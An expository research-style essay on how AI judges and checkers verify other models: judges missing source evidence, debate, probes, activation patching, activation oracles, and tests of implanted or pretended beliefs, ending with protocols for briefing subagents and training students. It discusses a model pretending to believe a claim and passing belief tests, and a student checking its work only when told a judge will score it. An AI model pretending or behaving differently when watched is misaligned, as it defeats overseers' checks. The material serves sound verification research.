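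In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. The judge read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When given the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A cautious reply can look like good practice to a judge that cannot see what the assistant read.

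A more capable judge did not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of correct claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the documents and 0.775–0.795 with them. The documents made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

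Missing evidence can make a judge too suspicious. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries without seeing the original articles, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones. A model trained with such verdicts as a reward could learn to avoid true statements.

The kind of evidence also matters. Many developers give the judge a reference answer (an example of a correct output) because they already have one. The table shows Gemini's balanced accuracy with different kinds of evidence.

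| Evidence besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A reference answer helps a judge when only one answer is correct, although part of this gain is mechanical because a correct output repeats the reference. A news summary, however, can be faithful to its article and still include different facts from the reference summary. The judge apparently treated a fact's absence from the reference as a sign of error, even when the fact was in the article. Given both the article and the reference, it flagged 70% of correct sentences, more than twice as many as with the article alone.

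Even the question can mislead a judge that lacks the source. On questions with one correct answer, Gemini flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark others wrong. If so, the judge made an egocentric assumption by treating its own belief as the standard for the output. The prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

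In a set of answers based on retrieved passages, the judge was shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Irrelevant evidence led to more false alarms than no evidence. Kumar and colleagues counted 7.5 false alarms per correct answer when the judge had the true source, 12.4 when it had no source, and 20.9 when it had a different answer's source.

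Evidence mattered even more when a model acted on the judge's reports. Kumar and colleagues had models write texts that had to meet specific requirements and then revise them once. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements, but this fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that could not see the requirements. Models that were only told to revise reached 87%, and those given an accurate list of failures reached 90%. Most deployed judges can at least see the user's request, but feedback from a judge that saw the request without the requirements lowered the share met nearly as much. On a question-answering task, feedback from a judge that lacked the source also made the answers worse.

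The evidence that sources help judges is fairly strong because it comes from several datasets and three judges, but the finding about reference summaries comes from only one dataset and one judge. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, tested 81 predictions, and only 32 met the standard they had set in advance. The source helped very little in some tasks, such as judging summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700.

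Yue and Vance's results suggest that evidence cannot fully compensate for an unsuitable threshold. With the normal threshold, their judge that saw the correct answers taught Llama to keep all the former-state capitals. When they made that judge accept only 35% of answers, Llama again gave up former-state capitals more readily than present-day ones.

### Debate before a judge that has not read the source

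Debate is a proposed way to bring out the relevant parts of a source that is too long or too technical for a judge to read. Two models that have read the source argue for opposing answers, and the judge, which has not read it, decides between them. Kumar and colleagues say debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues come closest to their own design. Those experiments compare judges that can and cannot read an article, but only on a single reading-comprehension task.

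The case of the second floor shows how debate could help. If one model argued that the passages gave no cost, its opponent could quote the sentence with the price range. A simple program could confirm that the sentence appears in the passages, so the judge would not have to trust either model. The finding that 11% of a source can be enough suggests that a few quotations might often settle a dispute. But that 11% consisted of sentences a program chose for their closeness to each claim, so the finding may not apply to quotations that debaters choose to help them win.

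It is harder to prove that something is missing, because if the passages gave no cost, no quotation could show that. The judge would have to infer it from the opponent's failure to quote a cost, which is good evidence only if the opponent would have found one had it been there. A judge that assumes a weak debater has searched the source thoroughly will mistake that failure for proof.

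## What it takes to verify another model's beliefs

A judge in a debate has to infer what the debaters know from what they say. A main agent has a similar problem with a subagent, and so does a model that trains another model. Suppose the main agent in the billing example has told a subagent to round refunds down to the whole cent. The main agent needs to verify that the subagent believes "refunds round down" and applies this belief wherever refunds come up. If a second subagent prints the invoices, the main agent also needs to know what the first believes about the second. Otherwise both subagents may make the same correction, as when two agents each added the sales tax.

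A correct answer to one question establishes none of these things. Suppose the main agent assigns a 50% probability to the subagent having taken in the rule, and asks it whether the shop rounds refunds down or to the nearest cent. A subagent that has taken in the rule will answer "down". One that has not will guess, and will answer "down" half the time. Hearing "down" should therefore raise the main agent's probability only to two thirds. Asking again in the same words adds little, because a model that guessed "down" once will probably do so again.

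A subagent that knows the rule may still not apply it when writing code, just as role-playing models often ignored what they knew about a character's limits. The answer "down" also doesn't show what the subagent thinks its partner knows.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for treating a pattern inside a model as a belief. Accuracy means the pattern matches the truth on matters the model should know about. Coherence means it is logically consistent, so that a claim and its opposite are not both treated as likely. Uniformity means the same pattern works across subjects, and use means the model's behaviour depends on it. Accuracy and coherence are not enough, because many patterns could roughly satisfy them.

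Some philosophers hold that a system believes something if its words and actions follow a suitable stable pattern, without requiring any particular internal pattern. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) starts from this view. It suits a main agent, which can usually observe a subagent's words and actions but not its activations. However, the main agent can observe them in only a few situations and has to predict what the subagent would say and do in others.

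### Asking and restating

A model can check another model's beliefs by asking it questions, which requires no access beyond a conversation. Asking a subagent to restate its instructions can reveal that a message never arrived or that the subagent misread it. But a subagent that replies "round the refunds down" may only be copying the words. A better question is what a customer should get when a refund comes to 4.508 euros. Rounding down to the cent gives 4.50 and rounding to the nearest cent gives 4.51, so the answer shows which rule the subagent is applying. A refund of 4.503 euros would be a poor test because both rules give 4.50.

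The form of the question also affects what a test shows about a model's beliefs. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open-weight models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm these facts before they could produce them, so a "yes" is weaker evidence of learning than an answer the model produces itself. The researchers then continued training with a new answer in place of the old one. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but could still accept the old one as well as the new one when asked whether each was correct, since nothing in the training had ruled out the old one.

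A main agent that asks only "Do refunds round down?" might get a "yes" from a subagent that would also say "yes" to rounding to the nearest cent. The main agent should ask an open question, such as "How are refunds rounded?", and also ask whether they round to the nearest cent.

Models are less reliable when they explain their own decisions. Freedman and Toni had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options that differed in four attributes. For example, two drugs might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each model also named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers then fitted a formula to the model's earlier choices:

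$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is how much better A is on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. The inferred reason is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time. Part of this mismatch comes from the formula's errors. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its inferred reason favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name that reason. Among correctly predicted choices, agreement could be as high as 76%. The inferred reason is also an estimate, so a mismatch does not prove that the model misreported. Still, a subagent's explanation of why it rounded down is weaker evidence than a series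 of cases in which it rounded down.

### How a persona changes the answer

The name in a model's system prompt can also affect its answers. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents they had written, which stated that Qwen3 holds a particular belief and that the belief is false. One set said Qwen wrongly thinks the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid. The researchers then questioned the model under five system prompts. Half of the questions were about what Qwen believes and half were about the enzyme.

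Under every prompt, the model reported that Qwen makes this mistake. It made the mistake itself more often when the prompt called it Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude, and most often when told to play Qwen. In one pair of replies, which the researchers chose to show the contrast, it labeled the claim that the enzyme can function without lipoic acid "True" as Qwen and "False" as Claude.

The effect was moderate, and much weaker for false beliefs that could harm a user. It did not appear when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. The name "Qwen" may also have worked as an instruction to behave as the documents described, in which case the model's beliefs may have been the same under each prompt. Either way, an answer given under one system prompt is uncertain evidence of how the model will answer under another, so a main agent should question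 a subagent under the system prompt the subagent will work with.

### Behavioural tests and implanted facts

Behavioural tests check whether a claim affects a model's behaviour in situations that do not mention it. A tester can paraphrase the question, set a task in which the claim matters, argue against it, or force an answer from a model that declines to give one. Forcing an answer can reveal knowledge that a model withholds, as it did with a model that remembered the capitals but had learned not to name them. But a model that knows nothing will still pick the right rule half the time when forced to choose between two.

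Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combine such tests to measure how deeply a model believes a fact that researchers have implanted in it. They use three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning.
- Robustness: it keeps to the fact when it reflects further or when someone challenges it.
- Internal representation: its activations for the fact resemble those for statements it already treats as true.

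One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

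One study compared three ways to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

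AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents also used the facts, but usually defended them. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had little effect on facts implanted through synthetic documents.

The plausibility of the claim mattered a great deal. Training on documents worked well for events after the model's knowledge cutoff and for plausible but false earlier ones, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another league. It was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model only on physics problems would have made the belief look firm.

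A main agent's brief works like the system prompts in this experiment. The subagent will probably use what the brief states, but might drop it if another agent argues against it. This risk may be smaller for a rounding rule than for false facts, since the rule doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. The experiment tested only factual claims, not beliefs about what another agent knows.

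A model that is only pretending to believe something can pass many of the same tests. In another experiment, researchers used a system prompt to instruct Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model then scored 100% on four tests of belief, including one that asked it to think through which of two claims was true. It still scored close to 100% when the prompt also included a warning that the model had just been trained on something false.

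One possible remedy is to ask questions where playing along would harm someone. When the false fact was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the user clearly planned to drink it, the pretending model scored only about 20%. But a model trained on documents stating this falsehood scored even lower. The test may therefore miss implanted beliefs as well as pretended ones, or the training may not have worked.

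A subagent that only pretends to believe the shop rounds down is as useful to the billing program as one that does believe it, provided it keeps pretending in all its work. The difference matters when the subagent encounters a situation where it would stop pretending, and no finite set of behavioural tests can rule out such a situation.

### Reading activations with a probe

A linear probe looks for a claim in the model's activations instead of its answers. Researchers who have access to these activations can train one as follows:

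1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token. This gives a list of numbers, $h$, for each statement.
3. They fit a weight for each number and a constant $b$, so that the probe's estimate, $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.
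4. They test the probe on subjects that were not in its training data.
5. They apply it to the statement they want to know about.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how far a probe and a model's answers can differ. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic questions that each asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

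The researchers then trained a probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test and applied it to the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. Someone who saw only the answers would have thought the model could not tell the conclusions apart.

But most of this information was also available without a probe. Before it answers, the model assigns a score to every possible token. Let $m$ be the score for YES minus the score for NO. The model outputs YES whenever $m$ is above zero, as it was for all 1,200 questions, but $m$ was usually higher for valid conclusions. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.93 increased accuracy to 81.0%. Other kinds of prompt also produced better answers.

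| Method | Access needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-word answers | Conversation | 50.0% |
| Scores for YES and NO, with a new threshold | Output scores | 81.0% |
| Answers after four worked examples | Conversation | 81.4% |
| Probe | Activations | 89.8% |
| Answers after extended reasoning | Conversation | 90.2% |

The model did about as well as the probe when it could reason before answering, though the reasoning may have added new calculation instead of revealing a verdict the model had already reached. The probe's advantage over the output scores also shrank in larger models. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scores. A claim that a model knows more than its answers show should therefore include a comparison with better questions and output scores.

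Villuri and colleagues also found that the probe responded to more than logic. With the premises removed, a probe still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 82% of the time, compared with 96% with them, probably because it was detecting how plausible the conclusions sounded. Plausibility could not help on a task where an ant moves around a grid, because the right and wrong positions looked alike. On that task, the probe found almost nothing when the paths were too long for the model to follow.

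A probe that works in one context may fail in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which the AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The model's internal representation of general facts stayed roughly the same, but for questions related to the conversation, the representation reversed, so false answers looked true to the probe. The probe alone cannot show whether the model took on different beliefs for the role or the pattern that had marked truth came to mean something else.

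A probe for what a subagent believes about its partner's knowledge needs training examples in which both have read the pricing notes, neither has, only the subagent has, and only the partner has. If the examples cover only the first two cases, the probe could learn to detect whether the subagent itself knows the rule, while appearing to detect what the subagent thinks its partner knows. The egocentric assumption would then be built into the probe.

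### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. A subagent's activations probably reveal whether its brief was in English or German, but the language should not affect how it rounds refunds. Villuri and colleagues describe their probes as correlational because they did not change the activations to see what would happen.

Activation patching makes such a change. Suppose researchers run a subagent twice, with a brief that tells it to round down and with one that tells it to round to the nearest cent. They save the activations $h'$ from one layer of the first run and put them in place of $h$, the activations at that layer in the second run. The effect on the probability of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

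$$\log P(y\mid x,\,h\leftarrow h')-\log P(y\mid x).$$

If the second subagent now writes code that rounds down, the copied activations contained something that controls the rounding. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe can give.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a finer test in *MechELK*. They add a small amount of a single pattern to the activations and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They treat a large enough increase as a sign of genuine knowledge. This standard seems too low, because a pattern that only promotes the word "down" could pass by making "down" a more likely answer to the question about rounding, even though it would also make "down" a more likely answer to a question about which way an elevator is going.

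A more convincing experiment would test whether the pattern changes the subagent's code as well as its words, whether it leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and whether a random pattern of the same size has no such effect. It would also remove the pattern to see whether the rounding changes. If the rounding stays the same, the model may not use the pattern, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

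The same method could test beliefs about a partner. Researchers could copy activations from a run in which the subagent has learned that its partner has read the notes. If the subagent then leaves the rule out of its message, the copied activations probably affect what it assumes its partner knows. All of these experiments require access to the model's weights, which a main agent usually lacks when it works with a model over the internet.

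### Activation oracles

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle, by contrast, is a language model trained to answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a model trained to play Taboo, which gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle can name the word from the model's activations.

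Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activations reach the oracle. The model under study reads a prompt such as "Hint me", and researchers record its activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt has ten placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder $k$, the oracle's activation $r_k$ becomes

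$$\tilde r_k=r_k+s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert},$$

where $h_k$ is the recorded activation and $s$ is usually 1. The oracle thus receives the direction of each recorded activation, scaled to the size of its own, and then answers the question.

An oracle's answers don come with a reliable indication of confidence. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 secret words, and the oracles' most likely answers named the right word in 22–43% of cases. The oracles' stated confidence didn't help identify the correct answers, and one oracle claimed to be 100% confident almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times worked better, because answers that recurred were more often correct. In one example, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but the right one matched 75% of the repeated answers and the wrong one only 10%.

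Oracles did best when the researchers gave them the 20 possible words and compared the probability of each. Accuracy rose to 53–65%, and at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were correct. This method would suit the rounding rule, where the possible answers are "down" and "nearest", but it can't help someone find a belief they haven't thought of.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also reach a correct answer by reconstructing nearby text from the activations and answering from that text. If the brief contains "round down", an oracle might recover those words and report that the subagent believes the rule. That answer would show only that the subagent had read the brief, which the main agent already knew. The Taboo game avoids this problem because the secret word never appears in the text.

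In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the model it will examine can make the oracle less accurate. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of those versions. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different hidden word and 35% for those trained on a version with the same hidden word.

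A probe could still detect the word in the activations of the oracle that failed to name it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes training had made to the oracle's layers 18–23, the word became more likely again. This is causal evidence that the changes helped suppress it. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present throughout the training data, whatever the right answer was.

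The effect was smaller when the examined models had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and all the experiments used one base model. But the effect suggests that a checker trained on the model it will check may learn to overlook information that the model always represents.

### A protocol for briefing a subagent

A main agent usually can't access a subagent's activations, but it can still learn a good deal by controlling what the subagent reads. The steps below continue the billing example, in which one subagent handles refunds and another prints invoices.

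| Step | What it shows | Access needed | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the log for the brief and the pricing notes | The rule was in the subagent's context | Records of its messages and files | Whether it took in the rule |
| Ask what a refund of 4.508 euros should be | It can apply the rule when asked | Conversation | Whether it applies the rule without a reminder |
| Run its code on several amounts where the two rules differ | Its code follows the rule in those cases | The code | How it will handle refunds in other work |
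| Give a fresh copy the opposite rule and compare the code | The brief affects the rounding | A second run | Whether the original would react like the copy |
| Change only what a copy reads about its partner and compare its actions | Information about the partner affects what it does | Control over the copy's context | Whether its belief about the partner is true |

The fourth step is a causal intervention, like activation patching, but it changes the brief instead of the activations. It can reveal, for example, that the subagent rounded down only because it had copied an older function. In that case, a copy of the subagent given the opposite rule would round down too. The main agent should repeat the comparison a few times, since a model may write different code each time it runs on the same brief.

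The last step needs a task in which both possible mistakes matter. An extra sentence in a message does almost no harm, so a subagent that only has to write a message may include the rule whether or not its partner knows it. Sales tax is a better test. One copy of the subagent reads that the invoice subagent has already added the tax, and another reads that it has not. Only the second copy should add it. If both do, the subagent is not using what it read about its partner.

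The main agent must then check its own information about the partner. The refund subagent may reason correctly from a record that wrongly lists the notes as read. If the work also depends on what the invoice subagent thinks the refund subagent will do, the main agent has to repeat the test from the invoice subagent's perspective. Acknowledgements help less than they seem to, because each one that arrives adds only one more level of knowledge about what the other subagent knows. A convention for which subagent adds the tax would avoid most of this checking.

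The third step is enough for many briefs. If the main agent can run the finished code on every kind of refund that matters, it does not need to know what the subagent believes. The subagent's beliefs matter more when it will make decisions that nobody checks.

### A protocol for training another model

A model that trains another model has to predict how the student will behave in many more situations. For example, it might be teaching the student that the shop used to round to the nearest cent but now rounds down.

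Before training, the trainer should sample the student's answers many times, with and without the option to say "I don't know". To do this, the trainer only needs to be able to question the student and restrict its answers. The samples show which rule the student already tends to give, but a student that consistently gives a wrong answer will look as if it knows the rule. The trainer should also check whether the student will have the pricing notes when it works, because a student can learn from a better-informed teacher to answer confidently without the information to support it.

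After training, the trainer should ask an open question and then ask about both the old rule and the new one. These questions can catch a student that accepts both rules, but they do not show which one it will apply. The trainer should then set tasks that never mention rounding, such as writing a refund page or estimating the yearly cost of refunds. Some tasks should involve other shops, where the new rule does not apply, to check that the student has not learned to round everything down. These tests require a place to run the student's work, and they do not cover situations the trainer did not think of.

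The trainer should repeat some of these tasks under the system prompts the student will have when deployed, and have another model argue for the old rule. A student that rounds down only when given a particular name, or gives up the new rule after a short argument, does not rely on it consistently. These tests still cannot distinguish a lasting belief from a pretence that the student keeps up throughout.

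If the trainer has access to output scores, it can check whether the old rule remains almost as likely as the new one. If it also has access to activations, it can use a probe to look for a representation of the new rule, then use patching to test whether that representation affects the student's code. It should compare the results with those from the student before training, because a probe that finds the rule in both versions has not detected anything the student learned in training. Patching can show that a representation affects the code in the cases tested, but not that it will do so in every case.

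The trainer may also need to know what the student believes about its readers. The trainer can test this by giving the same task twice, saying once that a judge will score the work and once that a customer will use it. If the student checks its rounding only for the judge, the judge's scores will overstate the quality of the work customers receive. If the student's work is the same both times, it may treat both readers alike, or it may not have believed what it was told about who would read its work.

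Some of the tests must stay out of training. If the trainer rewards the student for passing all of them, the student may learn those particular answers, and passing will no longer show that it would apply the rule elsewhere. Someone other than the trainer should keep the withheld tests, especially if the trainer writes new exercises after seeing which tests the student failed.

### Checking the checker

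Every method that uses a model or a trained probe as a checker depends on that checker being reliable. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet decide whether an answer fitted the false fact or the true one, so their results depend on its judgement. A probe depends on the labels in its training data, and an oracle may have a blind spot. Another model could check each of these, but it would need checking too, and so on without end.

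The regress can stop at a check that does not require a model's opinion. For example, a program can run the refund function on 4.508 and compare the result with 4.50. People still have to determine the correct expected result from the pricing notes, but only once. Many claims about beliefs cannot be tested this way, because no program can directly look up what a subagent thinks its partner knows.

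For these claims, developers can measure how often the checker is wrong by planting cases with known answers. They could give some subagents the wrong rule and others the right one, then count how many of each the checker flags. Suppose it flags 90% of the subagents with the wrong rule and 10% of those with the right one. If 50 of 1,000 working subagents have misunderstood their brief, the checker will flag 45 of them along with 95 that understood it, so about a third of its warnings will be correct. It will pass the other 860, including five that misunderstood.

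Such estimates hold only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. An oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" might do well on planted cases about "moon" and still miss "leaf". Developers would need to plant the belief they are worried about, which they can do for a rounding rule but not for a belief nobody has thought to look for. A second checker may find some of what the first misses, but it will help little if it makes the same mistakes, as when several judges rejected the same correct answers.
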